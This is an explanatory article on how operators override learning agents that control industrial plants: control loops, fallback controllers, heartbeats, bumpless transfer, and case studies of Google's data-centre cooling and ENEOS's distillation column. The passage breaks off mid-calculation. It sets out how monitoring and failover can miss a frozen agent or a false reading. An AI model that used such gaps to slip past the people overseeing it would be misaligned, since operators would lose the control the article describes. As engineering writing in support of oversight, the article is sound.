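# Human override of learning agents that control industrial plants

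## How an industrial plant is controlled and where an override sits

Human override of a learning agent in an industrial plant is any act by which a person supersedes the agent's command, from changing a single value to stopping the agent. A learning agent (below, an agent) is a program whose control policy comes from data or simulation instead of from rules an engineer wrote. Some agents keep learning in service, and some of the newest run on large language models. Agents now set temperatures, flows or valve positions in a small number of chemical plants, buildings and data centres. Operators supervise an agent from a dashboard, which shows its state, its log and the health of its connections, and lets them start it, stop it or take manual control. The effect of pressing stop depends on the equipment that keeps working without the agent, most of which follows designs much older than the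 agents.

### A tank and its valve

Suppose an upstream unit pours 1.2 cubic metres of liquid a minute into a tank three metres high with a floor area of four square metres. A valve on the outlet pipe lets the liquid out, and a control loop is needed to keep the level at two metres. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the parts of such a loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures the level. A controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, the target value of two metres, and sends a command to the valve. The valve changes the outflow, the level moves, and the sensor sends a new reading.

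The controller is usually a PID controller, which adds together a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves* (2020) repeats an estimate from 2002 that PID covers more than 95 percent of industrial controllers. The figure is old, but Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, still describe PID as dominant in this kind of control. Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000), a manual for control functions inside plant instruments, sets out the standard equation. Without its smoothing and feedforward terms, and with the error *e* as the level minus the setpoint, the valve opening *u* is

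$$u = K\left(e + \frac{1}{T_i}\int e\,dt + T_d\,\frac{de}{dt}\right)$$

The proportional term responds to the present error. With a gain *K* of 50 percentage points per metre, a level 20 centimetres too high opens the valve by 10 points. If inflow rises and stays high, this term alone would leave the level off target, because the valve stays further open only while some error remains. The integral term removes that remaining error by adding up the error over time. With an integral time *T<sub>i</sub>* of five minutes, a steady error of 20 centimetres opens the valve another 10 points every five minutes. The derivative term responds to how fast the level is changing, so it starts to open the valve while a fast-rising level is still close to the setpoint.

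### The layers around the loop

A plant has hundreds or thousands of such loops. The conventional computers and controllers that run them make up the control system, which is arranged in layers. In the distributed systems that NIST describes for refineries and chemical works, a supervisory controller sends setpoints to controllers in the field and collects data from them. Loops can also be nested. For example, a loop regulating the flow to a reactor might calculate the setpoint for the tank's level. The loops' cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. Operators monitor the process's current state and history on a screen, where they can also change setpoints.

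Alarms alert the operator when a measurement leaves its normal range. In Rosemount's design, each PID controller has two high limits and two low limits on the measurement itself, and further limits on the gap between measurement and setpoint. Alarms on the gap are less useful once an agent writes the setpoint. If the agent chooses a dangerous setpoint and the PID controller brings the measurement to it, the gap closes and the gap alarm stops.

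The protection system is separate from the control equipment and shuts down or isolates the process at fixed limits, whatever the agent or the operator commands. It typically has its own sensors, logic and valves. On the tank, it could be a level switch at 2.8 metres that closes a second valve on the inlet. NIST notes that such systems are often independent of the control system, so a control system failure leaves them intact, but that some modern ones exchange data with the control system or even share a device with it. Full separation matters more when an agent can write to the control system, because its commands cannot reach a protection system that has no connection to the control system.

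If the outlet valve jams shut, the level rises by 30 centimetres a minute. It passes a high alarm at 2.4 metres after 80 seconds and reaches the protection switch after 160, and the tank would overflow after 200. Those 200 seconds are the tank's process safety time, the time from a fault to a hazardous event if nothing intervenes. An operator who waits for the alarm then has 80 seconds before the protection system acts.

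### Changing setpoints or moving valves

An agent can sit above the PID controller, choosing the level that the tank should hold while the controller works out the valve opening. It can also replace the controller and set the valve opening itself.

Manufacturers built both arrangements into their equipment long before learning agents arrived, for use by any outside computer. Rosemount calls them remote cascade, in which the computer writes the setpoint, and remote output, in which it writes the valve command. They respond differently when the computer stops writing valid values for longer than a preset time. A controller in remote cascade drops to automatic mode, in which the PID equation keeps running with a local setpoint. A controller in remote output drops to manual mode, in which no equation computes the output and a person has to set it. Engineers can configure these responses. Yokogawa's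 *YVP20S User Manual*, for a device built to the same standard, requires the algorithm to adjust itself so that a change of mode does not jolt the valve, a property that engineers call bumpless transfer.

If an agent that writes setpoints stops, the PID controller keeps the tank level steady and the plant loses only the agent's energy savings or yield gains. However, if the configuration keeps the agent's last setpoint as the local one, a bad setpoint stays in effect after the agent stops. If an agent that moves the valve stops and the valve stays at, say, 55 percent open, the level drifts with every change in the inflow, which can become an emergency. Someone must then control the valve by hand, unless engineers have provided a fallback controller, which is a conventional controller or rule set that runs the process when the agent is off.

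Setpoints are also easier to limit. Rosemount's controller accepts a highest and lowest setpoint and a maximum rate of change. A maximum setpoint of 2.3 metres for the tank stops the agent from choosing a level at which the alarm would sound. The controller also accepts limits on valve opening, but these protect the tank much less, because nearly any opening can be right or wrong depending on the inflow.

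Speed is another reason to have agents revise setpoints rather than move valves, at least for agents that run on large language models. *Agent Manufacturing* (2026) contrasts the fixed cycle times of industrial control with the random outputs and poorly bounded response times of such agents. A half-minute delay hardly matters if an agent revises a setpoint every hour, but if it moves the tank's valve, the delay would use up a good part of the 200 seconds. Agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error towards a numerical goal) can be small and fast enough for valves. But Bloor and colleagues point out that the standard methods alone do not guarantee a stable loop, or a level that settles exactly at its setpoint.

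The agent in *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves* moved a simulated valve directly. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) covers an agent on a real factory's energy system, where the engineers restricted its setpoints to a few fixed steps. The agent ran stably, but finer adjustment might have saved more. A middle course is to have the agent only retune the PID controller's constants. Bloor and colleagues report that many researchers now prefer to augment PID control in ways like this instead of replacing it.

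### What the dashboard shows and commands

The operator's process screen shows the tank, while the dashboard shows whether the agent is running, its last command, a log of earlier commands and the time since its last message. That time usually comes from a heartbeat, a short signal that a program sends at fixed intervals to show that it and its connection are working.

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposal for how software agents of any kind should report their state, includes an example of such a screen with twelve agents. The agents most in need of attention come first. At the top is one that the system can no longer reach, with its last known task marked as stale. Without that label, a reading that stays on the screen after updates stop would look like a current one. For the log, *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends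 recording who called which tool, with what values and what result, along with any operator override. The paper is about laboratory instruments, but a plant engineer needs the same entries to find out why the valve closed.

Operators and engineers use the word "override" for at least four acts, which differ in what controls a valve afterward.

| Act | On the tank | What moves the valve afterwards |
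|---|---|---|
| Correcting one value | The operator changes the agent's setpoint from 2.3 metres back to 2.0 | The PID controller, until the agent writes a new setpoint |
| Stopping the agent | The operator presses stop on the dashboard | The fallback controller |
| Takeover | The operator sets the valve to 60 percent by hand | The operator |
| Shutdown | The operator closes the inlet and stops the upstream unit | Nothing; the process is at rest |

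A correction may last only until the agent's next cycle unless the control system blocks further writes to that value. Stopping the agent works only as well as the fallback controller, and an agent that moves valves may not have one. Takeover is the hardest option for people. NIST warns that humans may be unable to control a process as quickly and consistently as it requires, which is one reason plants have automatic controllers. It still recommends that plants be able to move from full automation to an emergency state with more operator involvement, and then to fully manual operation. Shutdown requires the least judgement about the agent but loses the most production. It is also the only one of these actions that the protection system can take without a human decision.

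### Four ways an agent can go wrong

Suppose first that the agent sends a bad command that raises the tank's setpoint to 2.7 metres. The dashboard shows the agent running, with a fresh heartbeat and a normal log entry. The new setpoint is visible, but the error will be caught only by a person who knows roughly what level is sensible or by an automatic check that tests the setpoint against a sensible range. Otherwise the first warning is the high alarm at 2.4 metres. Any of the four overrides works here, provided that the bad setpoint is also removed.

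A frozen agent, whose calculation has hung while its last command stays in force, is harder to spot. The dashboard shows the fault within seconds if the calculation itself sends the heartbeat, but it keeps showing a healthy agent if a separate communication program does. That program may also keep rewriting the old command with a valid status, which prevents the timeout in Rosemount's controller from expiring. The tank is barely affected if a PID controller runs underneath the agent. If the agent commands the valve directly, a 10 percent rise in inflow lifts the level by about three centimetres a minute, and the alarm sounds after about 13 minutes.

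When the connection fails, the agent may still be computing good commands that never reach the control system. Dashboards show this malfunction best, because they display the growing time since the last message. But if heartbeats and commands travel by different routes, the heartbeats can keep arriving when the commands do not, and the dashboard looks normal. A stop command may also fail to reach the agent, which does no harm as long as the control system can disregard the agent without its cooperation.

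In the remaining case, the agent works correctly but the level sensor sticks at 1.9 metres. The agent, or the PID controller below it, keeps closing the valve to raise the level to two metres. The dashboard looks normal, and every command in the log makes sense for a level of 1.9 metres. The high-level alarm doesn't sound because it uses the same reading. Rosemount's controller switches to manual when its input has a "bad" status, but a stuck sensor can send a plausible number with a good status.

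Stopping the agent does not help with a false reading, because the fallback controller uses the same sensor. Taking over by hand does not help either if the operator relies on the same reading on the screen. The tank needs a second measurement: a gauge glass that someone walks out to read, a comparison of inflow with outflow, or the protection system's own switch at 2.8 metres.

### How many plants have such agents

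In 2026, agents that advise are common in industry, but agents that write to a running process are still the exception. Nobody seems to have a good count. Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 140 manufacturers, comes closest, with 18 percent for "physical AI / closed-loop systems", 40 percent for generative and agentic AI, and 42 percent for machine learning. These figures add up to 100, so they may be shares of reported AI uses rather than of companies. The closed-loop group could also include robots and other machinery outside process control. The survey also found that only about one use case in five has spread consistently across a company's sites.

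Conventional automation is far more widespread. The market research firm IoT Analytics estimates that 84 percent of process manufacturers use process automation and 78 percent use advanced process control. Machine learning in these plants mostly does not control equipment directly. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) finds that its widest industrial use is in soft sensors, models that estimate quantities too difficult or costly to measure directly, and lists reinforcement learning among the methods with niche applications.

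Agents built on language models have since multiplied, but mainly for work that supports the process rather than controls it. IoT Analytics (2026) counted 29 industrial agent products at that year's Hannover trade fair, 72 percent of them already on sale, with maintenance and troubleshooting as the main use. It judges such agents strongest at making recommendations, handling exceptions and carrying out tasks under supervision. The trade publication TechTarget likewise describes their work as coordination more than control. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Agentic AI*, describe industrial applications as early-stage and existing methods as limited in process control. In their proposed architecture, any command to physical equipment must still pass the plant's control logic and its interlocks, the fixed conditions that block an unsafe action.

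Where write access does exist, it tends to have narrow limits. According to IoT Analytics, a language model at the New Belgium brewery in Colorado receives live data from a centrifuge through a digital model of the machine. When a value leaves its permitted range, the language model triggers small adjustments within limits that people have set. A representative of Dell, which showed the system at the fair, gave the example of a 10 percent limit on any change, beyond which a human must be involved. Below the limit, the system makes the change and then notifies the operator, who can override it only afterward.

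## Google's data-centre cooling: returning control to the local system

In 2018, Google went well beyond the brewery's small adjustments by giving an agent direct control of the cooling in several of its data centres. The conventional controls stayed on site and could take over from the agent. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the agent worked and lists eight safeguards. It is a short company announcement with no failure data, but most later cooling agents use the same design.

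### From advice to direct control

At first, the agent only made recommendations. Google (2016) trained neural networks to recommend settings for its cooling equipment, and others to predict temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that it could discard recommendations likely to break an operating limit. In a test at a live data centre, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent. Operators vetted each one and carried it out themselves. According to Gamble and Gao, the operators learned some new practices this way, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but they found the work too laborious and asked whether they could have the savings without it.

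Every five minutes, the 2018 system's agent, a program in the cloud, took a snapshot of readings from thousands of sensors. Its neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The agent chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met its safety constraints, then sent it to the data centre. The local control system checked the commands against its own constraints before carrying them out.

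### The eight safeguards

Two of the safeguards are meant to stop bad commands before they reach the equipment. In the first, the agent estimates its confidence in each candidate action and discards those with low confidence. This helps most in conditions unlike the training data, where predictions are least reliable, though a network can also assign high confidence to a wrong prediction. The second is two-layer verification, in which the agent's software checks each command against limits that the operators have written, and the local control system then checks it against the site's own limits. The local check can also catch a command corrupted by a software fault in the cloud. Neither check will stop a command that is within the limits but wrong for the current conditions.

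Continuous monitoring checks for breaches of the safety constraints while the agent is running. If the agent breaks a constraint, an automatic failover puts the system into a "neutral state" without an operator having to notice the breach. Gamble and Gao do not define the neutral state.

Constant communication between the cloud and the site guards against a broken connection or a crashed agent. If the agent is absent for any reason, conventional rules and heuristics on site take over and keep the cooling running. A smooth transfer prevents the sudden change in the equipment's settings that the switch itself could cause.

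The remaining safeguard is human override, which takes precedence over the agent's actions. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the local rules then take over. Only this safeguard covers problems that nobody thought to write down as a constraint, such as a pump that sounds wrong to a technician.

Stopping Google's agent therefore did not require anyone to run the cooling by hand. But the override and the response to a lost connection could work only as well as the local rules did.

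None of the eight safeguards deals directly with a false sensor reading, which could mislead both the agent and the local rules. The system has thousands of sensors, so engineers could detect a false reading by comparing it with those from nearby sensors, but Gamble and Gao do not mention this.

### What the savings cost

Direct control improved cooling efficiency by 12 percent at launch and by about 30 percent nine months later. Gamble and Gao measure efficiency in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed, and compare it with performance before the agent took control. They attribute the improvement to training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million over roughly the same period. Changes in weather or equipment could also affect the comparison, and Gamble and Gao describe no correction for either.

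Google deliberately gave up some energy savings by confining the agent to a narrower operating range, which it planned to widen as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao do not estimate how much was lost. It can't be worked out by comparing the savings of 40 percent reported in 2016 and 30 percent in 2018, because the first figure is for total cooling energy and the second is for energy per unit of cooling. The narrower range probably also made the override more dependable, because the plant would be closer to its usual condition under the local rules when they took over.

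### Heartbeats and timeouts

Gamble and Gao don't say how the constant communication worked, but an example with invented numbers shows why an agent that sends a command every five minutes needs it. Suppose the connection breaks one second after a command arrives. The next command isn't due for another 299 seconds, so if a missing command is the only sign of failure, the local control system won't detect the failure for almost five minutes. If the last command closed the outlet valve on the tank from the previous section, the tank would overflow after 200 seconds, before the next command was due.

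Now suppose that the agent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and that the local system declares the connection lost at the third miss. If the connection breaks just after a heartbeat, the misses come 10, 20 and 30 seconds later. If it breaks just before a heartbeat is due, the first miss comes almost at once and the third about 20 seconds later. So the failure comes to light in 20 to 30 seconds. For an interval *T* and a limit of *N* misses, the delay *d* is

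$$(N-1)\,T < d \le N\,T$$

Waiting for three missed heartbeats avoids needless failovers. The agent sends one heartbeat every 10 seconds, or 8,640 a day. If the network loses one message in a thousand at random, a limit of one miss would switch the agent off about nine times a day, while three losses in a row would occur about once in 300 years. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so false alarms would be more common than that, but still far rarer than with a limit of one.

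The timer has to run on site, because a program in the cloud cannot report a failure after it has crashed. When the timer expires, the local system should stop accepting the agent's commands, start the fallback controller and alert the operator. It should also reject commands that arrive late, because the first command to arrive after an outage of a few minutes may be based on outdated readings.

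A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is running and that the message can get through. An agent with a badly trained policy can send its heartbeats on time while choosing the wrong water temperature. Engineers can detect a frozen agent or a stale reading by adding the number of the last completed calculation and the time of the newest sensor reading to the heartbeat. These additions would not detect bad decisions, so Google also needed the constraint checks and the operator.

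### Switching without moving the valve

Smooth transfer takes the most work when an agent moves valves itself. Lazic, Lu and colleagues tested such an agent on the server floor of a large data centre in a separate Google project, described in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, also published in 2018. Every 30 seconds, their learned controller set fan speeds and valve openings directly, replacing the existing PID controllers. They kept each command within a safe range based on past operation and limited the change between steps, partly because large changes can wear out the hardware. If they had switched back to the PID controllers, the smoothness of the transfer would have depended on those controllers' internal state.

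To see why, take a PID controller without its derivative term. Its output is

$$u = K_p e + I$$

where *K<sub>p</sub>e* is the proportional term and *I* is the stored value of the integral term. Suppose that an agent holds a cooling valve at 62 percent open. The proportional term comes to 3, and the stored *I* is 45, left over from the last time the controller ran. If the operator now stops the agent, the controller computes 3 + 45 = 48. The valve closes by 14 percentage points although nothing in the building has changed.

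For a bumpless transfer, the controller first sets *I* to the value that reproduces the valve's present position:

$$I = u_{\text{valve}} - K_p e = 62 - 3 = 59$$

On switching, the output is 3 + 59 = 62, and the valve stays where it is. The controller then adjusts it in the usual way as the error changes.

Since nobody knows when the agent will fail, the controller should repeat this calculation in every cycle while the agent is in charge. It should use the valve's actual position, not the agent's latest command. If the agent commanded 70 percent but a limit held the valve at 62, calculating from 70 would give an *I* of 67, and the valve would open by 8 points at the switch. The idle controller also shouldn't run normally in the background, because its integral term would keep adding up an error that the controller cannot correct, and could end up far from any sensible value.

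If the agent writes setpoints, a change in setpoint can cause the jolt instead. Suppose the agent has set the water to 8 °C and the local rules would set it to 6 °C. Switching to local control then changes the error by two degrees at once. With a gain of five percentage points per degree, the valve jumps by 10 percentage points. Lowering the setpoint by 0.1 °C a minute would spread the change over 20 minutes.

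Returning control to the agent can cause a jolt as well. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling agent whose valve commands can move by at most 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle, counted from the last command the equipment carried out, whoever issued it. Suppose an operator has moved a valve to 48 percent, and the agent, whose own last command was 75, now computes 80. The limit allows the agent to move the valve only to 58, whereas a limit counted from its own last command would have allowed 80, a jump of 32 points. The rule has not yet been tested in a real handover, because the agent has so far run only in shadow mode, in which it computes commands for 104 cooling units but the hotel's equipment does not carry them out.

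### Live trials in two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the fallback rules for such an agent in much more detail. DeepMind and Google worked with the building-controls company Trane Technologies to adapt the data-centre algorithm for a university plant that supplied chilled water to several buildings and for a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Trane's conventional rules, called the sequence of operations, served as the fallback controller.

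The agent sent 12 values every five minutes, including water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It had to respect 59 constraints on its commands and 24 on the resulting measurements. It could guarantee the command constraints by proposing only commands that met them. For the measurement constraints, it relied on predictions from ten neural networks trained on the same data. It discarded any action that the networks predicted would break a limit, and it kept a wider margin where their predictions disagreed. In about 5 percent of cycles, it tried an uncertain but promising action to learn from the result.

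The sequence of operations ran the plant by default, and the agent's commands had no effect until the building system's operator, Trane, flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the sequence of operations if the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or if it produced no command, either because of a software bug or because no action satisfied the constraints. Trane and the Google team could each disable the agent manually if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to flip the switch again for the agent to resume.

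Leaving agent control was therefore easier than returning to it. This prevents a faulty agent from repeatedly switching on and off, and gives someone a reason to find the cause before trying again. Ali and colleagues' software can return an agent to control automatically. It demotes the agent to shadow mode when its measured violation rate reaches 60 percent. Promotion takes at least five hours and requires a predicted rate below 40 percent, unless an operator promotes the agent directly. The gap between the thresholds makes rapid switching less likely, but nobody has to investigate the failure before the agent returns to control.

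Conflicting constraints caused some of the exits in the buildings. The facility managers had never needed to write down their limits so exactly, and some combinations ruled out every possible action. Luo and colleagues traced the conflicts and worked with Trane to remove them. Other exits were signs of bad data. Automatic checks caught many sensor faults, but the team found some only by watching the agent closely or by noticing that it had lost control of the plant. Recording every failover and its cause is therefore useful for maintenance as well as safety.

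The agent saved about 9 percent of the energy at one site and 13 percent at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the larger figure to the mixed-use complex. These results are better evidence than Google's comparison with past performance, because Luo and colleagues alternated the agent and the conventional rules from day to day for three months at each site, and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. They had also tuned those rules beforehand, which made them a stronger baseline. But both tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads.

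Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours of data after each switch between controllers, so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's result. They chose this interval for measurement and not as a safety margin, but it illustrates how an agent's decisions can keep affecting the plant long after someone has stopped the agent.

### When the fallback controller inherits a bad state

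Bumpless transfer keeps the valve where the agent left it, even if that position is wrong. If the operator pressed stop because the valve should not have been 62 percent open, the fallback controller still starts at 62 percent and corrects the position only gradually. An emergency may require a sudden move, so the operator needs a way to command one.

The fallback controller can also fail to keep the plant within its limits even when all its decisions are correct. Suppose that a building's chilled water must stay below 10 °C, and that the local rules would normally hold it at 7 °C. To save energy, an agent has switched off one of two chillers (the machines that cool the water) and let the temperature rise to 9 °C. Then demand jumps, the water starts to warm by 0.25 °C a minute, and the agent stops working. The fallback controller starts the second chiller at once, but it takes 10 minutes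 to deliver cold water. By then the water has reached 11.5 °C. If the water had started at 7 °C, it would have reached only 9.5 °C.

In the live trials, chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Before shutting one down, the agent would have had to predict whether the others could meet demand throughout that period. To make the learning easier, Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules for this decision instead of the learned model. This also prevented the model from making one of the decisions that would be hardest for a fallback controller to undo.

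An agent's workaround for a faulty instrument can also mislead the person taking over. At one point the temperature sensors inside the chillers read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, so the agent learned to set the chillers to 47 °F to bring the main supply to its permitted maximum of 45 °F. An operator who saw only the 47 °F setpoint might well have taken it for a violation and overridden it, making the supply 2 °F colder than necessary. If the chiller sensors were recalibrated, the same setpoint would send out water at 47 °F, above the limit, until the agent adapted or someone intervened.

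Luo and colleagues found that the fallback controller, called the sequence of operations, broke the limits on measurements about as often as the agent did, partly because some limits were too tight. When a violation triggers a failover, the controller that takes over may therefore keep violating the same limit.

The fallback controller inherits whatever state the agent leaves, so engineers have to limit the agent to states from which that controller can still recover. This is the aim of a general theory of switching to trusted controllers. In the chilled-water example, the agent would have to keep the water at or below 7.5 °C whenever the second chiller is off, because the temperature can rise by 2.5 °C before that chiller helps. A check against only the 10 °C limit would have accepted the agent's 9 °C.

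### What runs now

Google does not appear to have said publicly whether its 2018 agent still controls its cooling. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes a learning system at Google in the present tense but repeats the savings figures from 2016, so it is weak evidence of what runs today. Google reports an average power usage effectiveness of 1.09 for its data centres in 2025, which means that cooling and other overheads add 9 percent to the energy that the computers use. That figure depends on the buildings' design as well as on how Google controls them.

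Sources differ on whether Google's system uses reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it as a confirmed case, because no public primary source rules out ordinary predictive control. Luo and colleagues, however, describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to Google's. The safeguards would work the same way in either case. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes learned control of this type as still in its early stages in production-scale data centres.

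The most direct successor is the company Phaidra, which Jim Gao, who co-wrote the 2018 announcement, founded with two others in 2019, according to *Semantic Blindness* (Singh and Levstik, 2026). In *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure*, Phaidra advertises agents that manage liquid cooling and switch chillers on and off, and names Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave among its users. In *Virtual plant operator technology* (2024), it claims to offer most of the functions that Google listed in 2018.

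| Function | Google's system, as Gamble and Gao describe it | What Phaidra claims |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on commands | Checks in the cloud and again on site | Checks on the agent's setpoints and on local equipment limits |
| Lost connection | Constant communication between cloud and site | Heartbeats, with automatic failover to local control |
| Doubtful predictions or data | Removal of low-confidence actions | Checks for stale data and outliers; failover if a sensor drifts |
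| Fallback controller | Local rules and heuristics | A programmed sequence of operations |
| Smooth transfer | Listed as a safeguard | Not described |
| Human override | Exit from AI control at any time | A manual "kill switch" |

Phaidra's main addition to Google's list is a response to sensor drift, though local control may rely on the same sensor. Phaidra gives no timeouts, failover counts or test results for any of these functions, so a buyer would have to test them on site. Uptime Institute warns in *AI cooling optimization* (2026) that reported savings from AI cooling are not always comparable and may not predict what another operator will save.

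Phaidra's newest cooling agents also leave less time for a failover. Phaidra (2026) reports tests in data centres where the power drawn by AI chips can jump from idle to maximum within seconds. A PID controller reacts only after the coolant warms, a delay the company puts at three to five minutes. Phaidra's agent reads the power draw directly and sends new setpoints to the liquid-cooling units in under 10 seconds. The company claims this made temperature overshoots 75 to 80 percent smaller than with well-tuned PID control. If the agent failed as a load began to rise, a heartbeat with a 20-to-30-second timeout would detect the failure only after the agent should have acted.

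Phaidra also says that sites using its agent can safely run warmer water, because they no longer need to over-cool as a buffer against sudden heat. But the PID controller needs that buffer when it runs alone. If the agent stops during a jump in load, the PID controller takes over with less margin and its usual delay of several minutes. The chips would slow down to protect themselves, so the likely loss is computing time. To avoid that loss, a site that raises its water temperature would need a fallback plan that either cools the water quickly enough or reduces the computing load until the water is cool.

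## ENEOS Materials' distillation column: four years under agent control

Since 2022, an agent supplied by the automation company Yokogawa has controlled two valves at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, owned by the synthetic rubber maker ENEOS Materials. Conventional controllers could not handle these valves, so a person has to operate them if the agent stops. In Google's data centres, by contrast, conventional rules could run the cooling whenever the agent stopped. ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa report that the agent ran for 35 days in early 2022 without a person taking over, followed by more than four years of routine use.

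### Two valves and a column

The valves belong to a distillation column, a tower that uses heat to separate liquids with different boiling points. This one purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Some of the heat is waste heat from other processes, which is cheap but varies, and the rest comes from steam. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature can also upset the column. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. The article covers a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage. The other accounts of the column's performance also come from Yokogawa or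 its staff, so all the results below are the companies' own figures.

The plant's engineers had tried to automate the valves with PID controllers and with advanced process control, which uses a model of the process to choose setpoints for PID controllers. Sakura said that ENEOS looked for a task like this because it did not want to replace controllers that worked well. The plant therefore had no proven automatic controller to fall back on.

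Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the agent's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. It uses reinforcement learning and is designed to need few trials. Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa writes in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that about 30 trials on a simulator were enough for this column. In Yokogawa (2023), the announcement of the agent's formal adoption, Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute, attributes the agent's stability mainly to the knowledge of process control built into its reward function, the formula that scores its results during training.

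The agent sets the valve openings directly, which is usually riskier than writing setpoints for a PID controller. The column's slow pace probably offsets some of that risk. If people could control it with one adjustment every 15 minutes, they probably have at least a few minutes to respond when the agent fails, though neither company gives a process safety time.

### From simulator to direct control

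The project began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR. Engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the agent on it, then fed the agent past and live data from the real column. They checked whether the agent's control was stable, how it responded to problems, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions (Yokogawa, 2022). If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy savings were unclear, they went back to training.

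Past data are of limited use in such a review because they record only how the column responded to the operators' valve settings. If the agent would have opened a valve further than the operator did, reviewers cannot tell from the data how the level would have changed.

For the next six months, the agent proposed valve settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system. This showed how the real column responded to the accepted settings. If the agent made a proposal every 15 minutes, the operators judged about 17,500 proposals. Each rejection was in effect an override. The number of rejections and the reasons for them would show where operators and the agent disagreed, but neither Control Global nor Yokogawa reports them.

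The *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describes the same arrangement for a Yokogawa and JSR distillation column. The agent could propose only values within the equipment's safe operating range, and people decided whether to use them. For another project in the collection, ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks required their agent to signal when conditions lay outside its training data. The example requirements for the distillation column include no such signal, although it would help an operator decide when to doubt a command.

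During the six months of proposals, the valves stayed where they were until someone typed in a new value. Under direct control, the agent's commands take effect unless an operator or a safeguard stops them. Fixed rules limit the commands, the plant's alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can stop the agent at any time. ENEOS and Yokogawa also planned how to respond if the agent malfunctions.

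*Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) describes Yokogawa's standard design, in which the agent runs on its own station and exchanges data with the control system over a link. The control system can therefore keep running without the agent. The paper does not explain what the valves do if the link fails. If they hold their last position, the column will drift until an operator steps in, as the tank did with a frozen agent.

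Yokogawa also checked the agent against Japanese government guidelines on the reliability of AI in plants, its vice president Hiroshi Tanoguchi said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023). This was not an independent review. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the Yokogawa manager who proposed the project and the head of production engineering on the plant's side had both served on the committee that wrote the guidelines.

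### Thirty-five days and several phone calls

The agent first controlled the valves on its own for 840 hours, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, when the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance. Sakura reported no manual takeover and no off-specification product in that time. Yokogawa made a slightly weaker claim in 2022, that "basically, no human intervention was required".

One of the plant's staff told Yokogawa that operators had called several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could switch the agent off. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Yokogawa does not report what answer they got, but the agent evidently stayed on.

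The test's design gave everyone a reason to leave the agent on. Hasegawa writes that success required at least 30 days entirely under the agent's control before the maintenance shutdown. The run lasted 35 days, so a takeover on day 10, for example, would have left only 25 days, too few to start again. The absence of takeovers is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if operators could have stopped the agent without jeopardizing the test. The calls also suggest that some operators did not feel entitled to stop the agent without asking. That may not matter on a slow column, but in a faster process the phone call could use up the time available for the override.

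After the shutdown, the agent ran for about another year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C between seasons and the raw material changed daily. Yokogawa says the agent used 40 percent less steam than manual control had needed to maintain the liquid level. Yokogawa doesn't describe any correction for weather or production volume, and the plant didn't alternate between agent and conventional control the way Luo and colleagues did in their two buildings.

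According to Control Global, by 2026 the agent had operated for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without "model-related problems". That doesn't rule out operator takeovers. ENEOS might not count a takeover after a level sensor failure, for instance, as a problem with the model.

The four years may also cover more than one agent. In 2023, Yokogawa said that the same model had stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. Yokogawa later said that a new, more stable version had started running in April 2022 and that the plant's staff were already building another. The staff said they could return to the current version if the next one did not work. This gives the plant an alternative to manual control when an update goes wrong, but it won't help with a problem that affects both versions, such as a false sensor reading.

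### What an unused override proves

The plant's staff told Yokogawa that the agent's reliability was 100 percent. A record without takeovers cannot prove that, but it can put an upper limit on how often they occur. Suppose that takeovers happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is *e<sup>−λT</sup>*. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

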